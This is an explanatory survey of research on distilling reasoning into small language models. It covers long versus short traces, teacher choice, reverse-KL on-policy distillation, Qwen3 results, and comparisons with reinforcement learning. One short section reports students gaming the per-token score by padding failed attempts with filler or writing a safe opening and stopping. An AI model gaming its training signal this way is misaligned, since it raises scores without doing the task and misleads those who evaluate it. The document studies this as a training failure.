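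Li and colleagues call this the small model learnability gap, and suspect that a lack of subject knowledge contributes to it. The gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths than for the general model of the same size. They also found that training on long traces mostly changed how often students used words such as "wait" and "but". A student might therefore learn the style of careful reasoning without learning much of the reasoning itself.

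As a remedy, they mixed one long trace with every four short ones, which raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's score to 45.9%. Kajitsuka and colleagues later found that this comparison was flawed because the mixed training used larger batches, and so made only a tenth as many updates to the student. When they matched the batch sizes for a 7-billion-parameter student, training on the large teacher's solutions alone did at least as well as the mixture.

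They also compared the students' scores with their scores before distillation, which Li and colleagues had not done. In most cases, distillation had made the students worse at maths. The original experiment therefore mainly showed which traces lowered scores less. Runs with fewer updates also lowered scores less, so part of the problem may be that training moved the models too far from a well-tuned starting point.

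To give distillation more room to help, Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the teachers beat the students by over 30 points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and distillation now usually helped them. Averaged over all tasks and students, those trained on long traces scored 69.1% and those trained on short traces scored 68.1%. Students scored 68.0% with a 72-billion-parameter teacher and 67.5% with a 14-billion-parameter one. However, the smallest students learned better from the smaller teacher on eight of the 11 tasks where both teachers' traces reliably helped. They learned better from short traces than from long ones on only two of ten tasks.

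A strong teacher helped most where it supplied more correct solutions. On a bracket-closing task, the larger teacher solved 90 training problems and the smaller one 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When the students trained only on problems both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.3 points. Most of these results come from single runs with about 100 test questions per task, so small differences are unreliable.

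*MiCoTA* (2025) also found that long traces can harm small students. Instruction-tuned models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters got worse after training on a strong teacher's long traces, while a 14-billion-parameter model improved. *MiCoTA* then used the improved model to teach the smaller ones. Its shorter traces did less harm, but the small students still scored below their original level.

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student did well on long traces, probably in large part because it trained on so much data. DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples, while Li and colleagues used no more than 7,500. *Through the Valley* (2025) found that small models often get much worse when they train on 8,000 to 16,000 long traces. DeepSeek's student also started from a maths model, and Li and colleagues found a smaller gap for models of that kind.

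Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested long traces with much more data in *Scale or Reason?*. They had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained Qwen2.5 base models on the results. With 1.3 million general examples, the reasoning traces raised scores on open-ended maths problems at every size, by 5 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter student and about 20 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. With 300,000 maths examples, the smallest student scored 9.2% with reasoning traces and 14.5% without them, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student gained only 3 points from the traces. More data seems to help, but a very small model still gains less from long traces than a larger one.

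Long traces also take more compute. Those in this experiment were 5 to 20 times as long as the ordinary answers, so the same compute could train a larger student on ordinary answers. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on ordinary answers took less compute to train than a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning traces, and did about as well on open-ended maths. The smaller student still needs less memory, which may matter more on a phone or laptop. Developers can also save compute by training on ordinary answers first and using reasoning traces only for the last quarter of the examples, which gave most of the benefit.

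### How many examples, and who should write them

The s1 and LIMO projects each fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on no more than about 1,000 carefully chosen problems with solution traces. OpenThoughts instead built a dataset of more than a million examples.

Scores in Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, suggest that a small set of examples helps a large student more than a small one. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, and training on s1's 1,000 examples raised this to 50.0%. With another set of traces, a model of the same size reached 46.7% after 1,000 examples and 63.3% after 17,000. The 7-billion-parameter version went from 10.0% to 13.3% with 1,000 of those examples, a gain of one problem, and to 20.0% with all 17,000. A large model may already have most of the knowledge it needs,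 and a few examples can show it how to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning.

Cetin and colleagues also question whether a model trained to solve problems is the right kind of teacher. Their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model, sees both the problem and its solution and only has to write an explanation that connects them. They train it with GRPO, using the reward

R = S − λD

S measures how well another 7-billion-parameter model, the student, predicts the solution after reading the explanation. It is the average log-probability of the solution's tokens, plus a weighted term for the least likely one. A teacher could raise S by copying the solution into the explanation, so D penalises steps that make sense only to someone who has already seen the answer. D compares the teacher's token probabilities, computed with the solution in view, with the student's, computed from the problem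 and the explanation so far. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

This reward avoids groups without a signal, because it can rank explanations even for problems the teacher could never solve. The table compares the resulting explanations with edited DeepSeek-R1 traces as training data for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Training data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
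|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| R1 traces | 1,000 | 13.3% | 80.0% | 33.8% |
| Explanations | 1,000 | 20.0% | 80.4% | 41.9% |
| R1 traces | 17,000 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% |
| Explanations | 17,000 | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% |

The explanations did better in every comparison, but the AIME differences are one or two problems and those on MATH-500 are under a point. The GPQA-Diamond result with 1,000 examples is more convincing, at 16 more correct answers out of 198 questions. Even a tie would be a good result, since the teacher has about a hundredth as many parameters as R1.

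### Compounding error

During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text, but in use it has to continue its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. After the student makes a mistake, its next tokens are more likely to be wrong too, a build-up known as compounding error.

Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the student off the teacher's path. The student then has a 74% chance of staying on the path for 300 tokens, but only a 0.7% chance for 5,000 tokens, which is about the average length of DeepSeek's examples. Many departures are harmless because there are several ways to write a correct solution, but a student that writes long traces still needs some ability to recover.

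Patel (2026), in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, describes an extreme case. After training on solutions in an unfamiliar style, a model predicted 92% to 95% of the tokens correctly when reading the trace. But when it wrote by itself, it always began with its usual first word and never used the method it had learned. This problem did not show up in the training loss.

Traces that include mistakes and corrections might teach a student to recover from its own mistakes. In *Project Aletheia*, Dixit, Liang and Telang (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve logic puzzles, marking each contradiction it met and undoing the choice that caused it. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 496 of these traces, and a second copy on the same traces with the mistakes cut out. On 40 new puzzles, the first copy marked a contradiction and backtracked twice, and the second never did.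 Two cases could easily be chance, and the second copy had not been trained on the marker it needed to write. The study doesn't report whether backtracking led to more correct answers.

### Searches that students fail to imitate

Recovery matters most in problems that require search, where a solver has to try options and abandon those that fail. Patel argues that some searches can't be taught through written traces, even when a short program can carry them out. He wrote programs to solve nine types of puzzle and turned their steps into text. He then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model, which uses 3.5 billion parameters per token, on that text, training only a small set of added parameters. On four types that need no trial and error, such as unit conversion, the model got about 99% or more right.

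The model failed on puzzles in which symbols stand for unknown digits and operations. The solver has to find one assignment that makes several equations true at once, and no digit can be worked out from a single equation. Patel's program solved 71% of the puzzles. The model solved between 1% and 7%, although he tried eleven ways of writing out the search, as well as reinforcement learning. Three other models, with 3 to 21 billion parameters, solved at most 4%.

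An audit of the model's solutions found errors in the most common kind of step, where the model tested several options and then decided whether to rule out a candidate. The arithmetic in these steps was always right, but the decision followed from it only 35% of the time. In one case, the model needed a product ending in 4, wrote that 6 × 4 ends in 4, and concluded that nothing matched. The phrase "none matches" was always true where it appeared in the training traces, so the model could learn to write it without learning to check.

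When Patel added the full symbol key to the prompt, accuracy rose from 3% to 57%. With half the key, it rose only to 5%. He concludes that a student can imitate a procedure only if each step follows from the text before it. The test supports this, but the key also makes the puzzles much easier, and there were only 42 of them. Patel also capped every answer at 7,680 tokens and ran each experiment once. The results show that this kind of search is hard to teach under tight limits, which is a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

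A student model can copy a procedure too literally, even when the procedure involves no guesswork. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) studied a task that a simple program solves by checking features one at a time. A small model learned the task better from the program's traces than from traces by Anthropic's much larger Claude models, although both sets were always correct. But the model trained on the program's traces had learned to make about ten checks, and it still made ten when there were only three features.

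Patel describes how the winners of the competition that supplied his puzzles got around the difficulty with search. They computed the possible solutions to 4,205 patterns of symbols in advance and trained their model to memorise them. The model then only had to recall a short list of solutions and test them against the other equations. The winners scored 92% overall, compared with about 85% for Patel.

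Patel himself had some success with another type of puzzle, in which the model had to find a hidden rule for changing eight-bit strings. Training on traces he wrote by hand left the model at about 5% accuracy, because they gave the right rule without showing how to find it. He then had a partly trained version of the model attempt the puzzles and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. Its accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. The model could follow these traces because it had already carried out every step in them.

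## Distillation on the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation also trains a student on its own text, but it uses failed attempts as well as correct ones. The teacher scores every token, so the student gets feedback on everything it writes, including what follows its own mistakes.

### The score for each token

The usual measure of how far the student is from the teacher is the reverse KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. At one position in the text, it is

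D = Σᵥ p(v) [log p(v) − log q(v)]

where v runs over the vocabulary, and p(v) and q(v) are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for token v after the same preceding text. D is zero when the two models agree completely and positive otherwise.

The weights p(v) make D an average over tokens that the student itself might write. The student has already picked one such token in its attempt, so log p − log q for that token is an unbiased estimate of D. Training should make D smaller, so the token's advantage is the same quantity with the sign reversed:

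A = log q − log p

The gradient of D leads to the same formula. It is the average, over the student's tokens, of (log p − log q) times the gradient of log p, plus the average of the gradient of log p. The second average is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. A step that reduces D therefore raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to A, just as GRPO does with its own advantage.

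Suppose the student has written "23" in the apple problem, and only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |
| − | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 |
| apples | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.69 |

If the student writes the plus sign, that token's advantage is log 0.1 − log 0.6 = −1.79, so the update makes the plus sign less likely. If the student writes the minus sign, the advantage is log 0.5 − log 0.2 = +0.92, so the update makes the minus sign more likely. The average of the three advantages, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.75, so D is 0.75.

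Strictly speaking, the training signal for the plus sign should also include the scores of all later tokens, because the plus sign affects what the student writes next. Thinking Machines left the later scores out and reported that including them didn't improve results. Its researchers could start from a reinforcement learning program that penalises distance from a reference model. They only had to replace the reference model with the teacher, which can take a single line of code.

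Scoring only the token the student wrote at each position seems to be enough. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, got similar results when they instead scored the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Training was clearly worse only when they always scored the student's single most likely token, even if the student had written a different one.

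### One verdict or thousands of scores

Reinforcement learning gives a 5,000-token attempt a single verdict, while on-policy distillation scores every token. Many of those scores are close to zero because the student and teacher agree, but the others show where they differ. On-policy distillation still scores every token when all eight attempts in a group fail, a case in which the model learns nothing under GRPO.

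The developer doesn't need groups of attempts at the same problem. With the total number of attempts fixed, Wang, Wang and colleagues found in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) that one attempt at each of many problems worked better than two or eight attempts at fewer problems. The problems don't need reference answers, and the student needn't finish an attempt before the teacher scores it. Scoring also takes fairly little compute, because the teacher can process a whole attempt in one pass instead of writing it token by token.

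Thinking Machines tested how much the extra feedback helps. It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on maths with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. Thinking Machines estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less computation than the reinforcement learning, partly because it also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

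Another run trained the base model on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem, and the model came close to the teacher's AIME score. Reinforcement learning on one problem often teaches a model to memorise the answer, whereas in distillation the teacher grades every part of the solution.

Reinforcement learning is still needed despite these savings, because the teacher in both runs had learned its skill that way. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation can quickly copy that strategy once a model has found it.

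### MiniLLM and GKD

The idea is older than reasoning language models. Thinking Machines cites DAGGER, a 2010 method in which a teacher evaluates the situations a learner gets into. Two 2023 papers applied on-policy training to language model distillation.

Standard distillation approximately minimises forward KL. In *MiniLLM*, Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for minimising reverse KL instead. Forward KL weights each difference by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to text the teacher is likely to write. A small student may not be able to copy everything the teacher does, and it can end up giving too much probability to text the teacher would almost never write.

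Suppose a teacher uses two good methods equally often and writes nonsense 0.1% of the time. Student A uses each method 40% of the time and writes nonsense the other 20%. Student B uses one method 98% of the time, the other 1.9%, and writes nonsense 0.1%. Forward KL is 0.22 for A and 1.30 for B, so minimising it favours A. Reverse KL is 0.88 for A and 0.60 for B, so minimising it favours B. B is better for maths, where one correct solution is enough, because it rarely writes nonsense.

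Gu and colleagues trained students with 120 million to 7 billion parameters to follow instructions, and these students did better than those trained with standard distillation. But with the basic method, some students learned to give empty answers, because each token's score is zero or negative on average and a longer answer therefore tends to have a lower total. To prevent this, the researchers averaged the later scores instead of adding them up. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, which the teacher scored highly, probably because repetition is easy to predict once it has begun. The researchers reduced this by drawing each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student probabilities.

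The other 2023 method is GKD (generalized knowledge distillation), by Agarwal and colleagues. According to *An RL View of OPD* (2026), GKD trained students on both their own text and the teacher's. It trains the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities directly, while MiniLLM treats the teacher's scores as rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also compared several ways to measure how much the two models differ.

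### Results for Qwen3

Alibaba used both kinds of distillation for its small Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, each student first trained on the teachers' written answers. It then wrote its own answers, and training brought its token probabilities closer to those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

Alibaba also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning. Both runs used maths and programming problems and started from the same 8-billion-parameter student, which had already learned from written answers.

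| 8-billion-parameter student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0% | 42.8% | 92.4% | 42.0% | 55.6% | – |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 94.8% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 97.0% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation scored higher on every test and used a tenth of the GPU time. The AIME scores are averages over 64 attempts per problem, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the differences of 7 and 10 points.

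The report also argues that distillation expanded what the student could solve. Its evidence is that pass@64 rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both unchanged. Each gain is one extra problem, which is very weak evidence on a question that researchers still dispute.

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in a simpler form. Its researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 problems with written solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The teacher was Alibaba's finished model of the same size, which worked slightly better as a teacher than the 32-billion-parameter one.

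They estimate that this last step took 9 to 30 times less computation than reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more written solutions. The figure is 9 if the solutions already exist and 30 if the computation needed to write them is included. They estimated that the fine-tuning would take about 2 million problems by extending the trend from their own fine-tuning run, but they didn't test this.

The estimate also leaves out training on the first 400,000 problems, which took more than twice as much computation as the on-policy step. Including that computation on both sides reduces the saving to a factor of roughly 3 to 4. Neither the estimate nor Alibaba's figure of 1,800 GPU hours includes training the teacher. A developer can skip that step if someone else has already trained a suitable teacher and released it for download.

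### What makes a teacher useful

Even a strong teacher can fail completely. Li and colleagues compared teachers for the same students and concluded that the teacher's reasoning must be compatible with the student's, and that the teacher must have capabilities the student hasn't already learned.

To test compatibility between teacher and student, one experiment paired a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with two 4-billion-parameter teachers that had broadly similar scores. One teacher was Alibaba's finished model with its long reasoning switched off. The other was a base model trained with GRPO, and the student scored higher when trained with this one. At the start of training, the student's most likely next tokens on its own text overlapped more with the GRPO teacher's than with the other teacher's. The overlap later became similar for both teachers, but the gap in the students' scores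 remained.

For the second condition, the researchers used DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student to teach the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both had trained on the same examples. The small model barely improved, even though its teacher scored much higher. It improved far more when taught by Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which is the same 7-billion-parameter model after further reinforcement learning.

In the most revealing test, Li and colleagues ran distillation in reverse. The student was JustRL-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and then trained with reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model before reinforcement learning. JustRL lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. They then repeated the test with the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher. JustRL fell to about the same level as in the first test, even though this teacher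 scores slightly higher than JustRL did before the test.

On-policy distillation therefore moves a student towards the teacher's token probabilities, whether or not this improves its answers. When the two models distilled from R1 taught JustRL, they apparently made such similar predictions on its text that the larger model's better scores made no difference. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model closed more than 80% of its accuracy gap with JustRL when JustRL was the teacher.

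The same pull toward the teacher can restore abilities that fine-tuning has weakened. Thinking Machines fine-tuned the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on a mixture of company documents and chat, which lowered its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 85% to 79%. They then trained the fine-tuned model with the original model as its teacher. Its score recovered to 83%, and it kept its knowledge of the documents.

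### Signals that fade or mislead

The distance between student and teacher can stop shrinking long before the student matches the teacher. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained three students with seven teachers for 200 updates. The first row of the table covers programming and the others cover maths.

| Student | Teacher | Gain in points | Share of the gap closed |
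|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Itself after RL; Qwen3, 14 billion | 7.7; 0.8 | 77%; 13% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion, after RL | 22.8 | 48% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.1 | 14% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | Itself after RL (JustRL) | 12.0 | 71% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | Skywork, 7 billion | 6.3 | 20% |
| R1 student, 1.5 billion | R1 student, 7 billion | 2.8 | 16% |

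The divergence between student and teacher fell by an average of 96% when the teacher was a version of the student after reinforcement learning, but by only 25% when the teacher was a larger model. The largest gain in accuracy still came from a larger teacher, so a developer who wants the most accurate student, rather than the closest copy of a teacher, might choose that one.

The results also fit the idea that a teacher must have learned something the student has not. The larger teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning produced gains of 22.8 and 6.3 points, while the other teachers produced gains of less than 3 points.

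Zhao and colleagues estimated the strength of the learning signal by dividing the squared size of the gradient by the remaining divergence. With larger teachers, this estimate fell about tenfold while more than 60% of the divergence remained, and they don't know why. The estimate is noisy because it includes random variation between batches.

Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions first can prevent such failures. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 of the teacher's answers, and on-policy distillation then worked much better than without this step. Zhao and colleagues tested the same step on two students, which scored 40.2% and 22.6% with it and 42.7% and 22.7% without it. These students had already been through post-training, and their teachers were larger models from the same series without extra reinforcement learning.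 Fine-tuning can make a base model's style more like its teacher's, but it can't help if the teacher has no new skills for the student to learn.

A teacher's scores can also favour wrong attempts. Wang and colleagues measured how informative a teacher is by subtracting the average token score in the student's incorrect attempts from the average in its correct ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter base model as the student, this difference was persistently negative for their strongest teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. For a 1.7-billion-parameter GRPO teacher, it started negative but later became positive.

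The smaller teacher produced a slightly better student, which averaged 28.1% across seven maths tests, compared with 26.7% for the larger teacher's student. The paper describes the larger teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025, but its results table gives 9.4% to 13.5%. When the student was a finished 1.7-billion-parameter model instead of a base model, the larger teacher led to slightly higher scores on three of four competitions.

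Li and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter teacher that failed with their R1 student scored correct attempts higher about as reliably as JustRL, which succeeded, so an uninformative teacher can't be the whole explanation. They suspect that the failing teacher's scores pushed the student in conflicting directions and cancelled out, but they haven't tested this.

### Long attempts and earlier mistakes

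A student can improve its average reverse KL score without solving more problems, for example by padding a failed attempt with filler tokens that score close to zero. The filler dilutes the penalty, much as GRPO's division by length does. Thinking Machines calls reverse KL "unhackable" only in the sense that a low divergence always means the student behaves in a way the teacher considers likely.

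Wang and colleagues saw the student's attempts grow longer until they reached the length limit, while the average score rose and accuracy collapsed. In another run, the student learned to write a safe opening such as "We are given the problem" and then stop.

Limiting extreme scores helps. One method cuts off any score outside a fixed range. Another replaces a score x with log(1 + |x|) and keeps its sign, so that −1.79 becomes −1.03 and −13 becomes −2.64. Large disagreements still count for more but can't dominate an update. For the base student with the smaller teacher, the log method raised the seven-test average from 28.1% to 30.4%. With the larger teacher, cutting off the scores worked better.

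The teacher's advice also gets worse as an attempt goes on. Li and colleagues took student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Attempts this long probably come from unusually hard problems or have already gone wrong, so the decline may be smaller for typical attempts.

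Training gave the best results with limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the student's output first became erratic near the end of its attempts, then closer to the beginning.

A teacher may also continue a student's mistake instead of correcting it, as in the apple problem. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attempts with mistakes dominate training. They used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 904 problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student became more similar to the teacher.

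If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, eight falls out of eight would give a two-sided p-value below 0.01. But the configurations shared much of their data and often the same 30 AIME problems, so their results weren't independent. Three runs of one configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points, and the untrained student scored between 40.0% and 46.7% in repeated tests.

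The training code worked in an easier setting, raising a 0.5-billion-parameter student's GSM8K score from 43.6% to 48.2%. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the student, teacher and difficulty all differed between the two settings. The results are a good reason not to train only on hard problems, but they don't prove that the teacher's response to earlier mistakes caused the decline.

### How much small students learn

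*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) measured how the results depend on the student's size. The teacher was the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the students were the versions with 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. They trained on 13,597 maths problems, writing one attempt of at most 7,168 tokens each time. The training used only the teacher's token scores, limited to between −1 and 1, with no reward for a correct answer.

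The experiment covered two modes. In thinking mode, a model reasons at length, writes a special marker to end its reasoning, and then answers. In non-thinking mode, it writes a solution directly. Thinking-mode students first learned the format from 5,878 short solutions, while non-thinking students started as base models.

The table shows averages over AIME 2026, AMC 2023 and 200 GSM8K problems. "Many attempts" means 48 per competition problem and 32 per GSM8K problem. An attempt counts as correct if any answer the student marks as final is right.

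| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Share of teacher's pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, 4 billion | 42.7% | 73.6% | 54.9% | 92% |
| Non-thinking, 1.7 billion | 29.4% | 64.6% | 44.0% | 74% |
| Non-thinking, 0.6 billion | 4.8% | 51.2% | 32.8% | 55% |
| Thinking, 4 billion | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 76% |
| Thinking, 1.7 billion | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 46% |
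| Thinking, 0.6 billion | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 34% |

The teacher scored 59.5% without thinking and 85.7% with it. The two smallest students still did better when trained with the teacher in its weaker, non-thinking mode, while the 4-billion-parameter student did better with the teacher in thinking mode.

The paper describes two limits on the student's score after training. First, the student's score on one attempt never exceeded what it could achieve before training in many attempts. This held on every benchmark, for every student size and for all three ways of starting the training, the third of which used longer solutions written by the teacher. Second, students stayed below the teacher's score, and smaller students stayed further below it. On AIME 2026, the teacher scored 67.4% in thinking mode, while the 1.7- and 0.6-billion-parameter students scored 5.7% and 0.4%.

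The ceiling set by what the student could reach before training is somewhat loose, because it would have been higher if the researchers had drawn more attempts. A more informative measure is how many attempts before training it takes to match one attempt after training. In thinking mode, one attempt after training was about as good as the best of four earlier attempts for the 4-billion-parameter student, and about as good as the best of two for the smaller students.

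Most of the improvement came from problems the students had already solved at least once, with at most an eighth coming from problems they had never solved. An important exception was the 4-billion-parameter student in thinking mode. The number of AIME 2026 problems it solved at least once in 48 attempts rose from 12 to 21 out of 30.

### Finding an answer without stopping

The smallest students did badly in thinking mode partly because they ended their reasoning less and less often. Over the first ten training steps, the share of attempts with an end marker fell from 62% to 21% for the student with 4 billion parameters, from 45% to 13% for the one with 1.7 billion, and from 58% to 11% for the one with 0.6 billion. This happened just as typical attempts began to reach the length limit. In non-thinking mode, students of all sizes kept finishing their answers.

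*Solving Without Stopping* traces the failure to where the teacher assigns a high probability to stopping. At points where students ended their reasoning, the teacher's median probability for the end marker was 0.98 for the largest student, 0.76 for the middle one and 0.67 for the smallest. In a typical attempt that ran to the limit, the teacher's probability for the marker never rose above about one in ten million. The student therefore got no penalty for continuing, and nothing else in the training rewarded it for finishing. A verifier that rewards only finished, correct answers would add an incentive to finish.

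When a student ended its reasoning, distillation mostly preserved that behavior if it led to a right answer and removed it otherwise. Before training had much effect, the 4-billion-parameter student was right in 52% of the attempts it finished, the 1.7-billion-parameter student in 13% and the smallest in 4%. Late in training, the largest student still ended its reasoning in 23% of training attempts, compared with 6% and 2% for the others. That student could also finish most problems in the final tests, which allowed up to 30,720 tokens.

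Many of the smallest students' wrong answers therefore turned into missing ones. For the 0.6-billion-parameter student, the share of attempts with only wrong answers fell from 43% to 13%, while the share with no marked answer rose from 33% to 58%.

The researchers searched these unfinished attempts for correct answers that had at least three digits and did not appear in the question. They found them in 30% of the 1.7-billion-parameter student's unfinished attempts and 24% of the smallest student's. For comparison, the answer to a different problem appeared in about 4%. The correct answer typically appeared in about the first fifth of the text, and the student then kept writing for more than 20,000 characters. Some of these numbers may have been intermediate results or guesses, so their presence doesn't show that the student had solved the problem.

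Starting with 1,524 of the teacher's own solutions, which were about three times as long as the short ones, didn't fix the problem. After distillation, the 1.7- and 0.6-billion-parameter students never finished an attempt in the tests, and marked an average of 186 and 150 answers per attempt, respectively. They often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 39.4% when an attempt counted as correct if any marked answer was right, but 25.4% when only the last marked answer counted.

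A better starting model reduces the problem. Alibaba's released 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, itself a product of distillation, finished its reasoning in about 73% of attempts when further training with the 8-billion-parameter teacher began. Within 20 steps, that share fell to just over 40%. The share of attempts that ended with a right answer stayed at about 31%, so the drop was mainly in wrong answers.

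The researchers then inserted the end marker into this model's unfinished attempts and let it answer. It was right 36% of the time on problems it had usually solved before the extra training, but only 5% of the time on problems it had never solved.

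## Reinforcement learning and distillation compared and combined

Three published comparisons of reinforcement learning and distillation disagree, mostly because they used very different teachers and tests. DeepSeek found a large advantage for distillation, Mistral found a small one, and a group based mainly at Oxford found that reinforcement learning usually works better.

### Three comparisons

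DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model in two ways. With reinforcement learning alone, the model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. When fine-tuned instead on solution traces from *DeepSeek-R1*, it reached 72.6% and 57.2%. Boizard and colleagues report average scores of 58.45% for reinforcement learning and 71.55% for distillation over several benchmarks.

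*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a 24-billion-parameter student. The teacher was Magistral Medium, a larger model that Mistral had trained with reinforcement learning and no distillation. Boizard and colleagues report that the student averaged 60.71% after distillation and 58.91% after reinforcement learning, a gap of 1.8 points, compared with 13.1 in DeepSeek's experiment.

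In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on eight base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used the questions, prompts and GRPO settings of SimpleRL-Zoo and, where possible, the models Zeng and colleagues had already trained. For distillation, a teacher wrote one solution to each of the roughly 8,000 questions, and the student trained on each solution once. The teacher was SimpleRL-Zoo's 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning for every student except the smallest, which learned from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The scores below are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and a larger set of MATH problems that overlaps with MATH-500.

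| Base model | Before | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | – |
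| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |

Reinforcement learning beat distillation for seven of the eight models, usually by less than 5 points. The 28-point lead for Llama 3.1 looks doubtful because it depends on a MATH-500 score of 59.0% after reinforcement learning, while Zeng and colleagues reported 23.0% for the same model. If the model scored 23.0% on both sets of MATH problems, the lead would shrink to about 4 points.

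### Why the results differ

The teacher is the biggest difference. Javaheri and colleagues' main teacher was trained with the same reinforcement learning as the students it was compared with, and it was hardly better than the best of them. Zeng and colleagues measured 80.2% on MATH-500 for this teacher, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 78.8% after reinforcement learning, so distillation could add very little. On AIME 2024, this teacher scored 14.2%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%.

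Javaheri and colleagues tried stronger teachers, and the results got worse. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% with DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter R1 student as its teacher. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, it averaged 54.4%, lower than before training. Trace length probably explains much of the decline. Both teachers usually write long traces, but the tests cut every answer off at 2,048 tokens. R1 averages 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 contests. A student that learns to write traces this long will often reach the limit before answering, so these tests can't measure how much long traces help.

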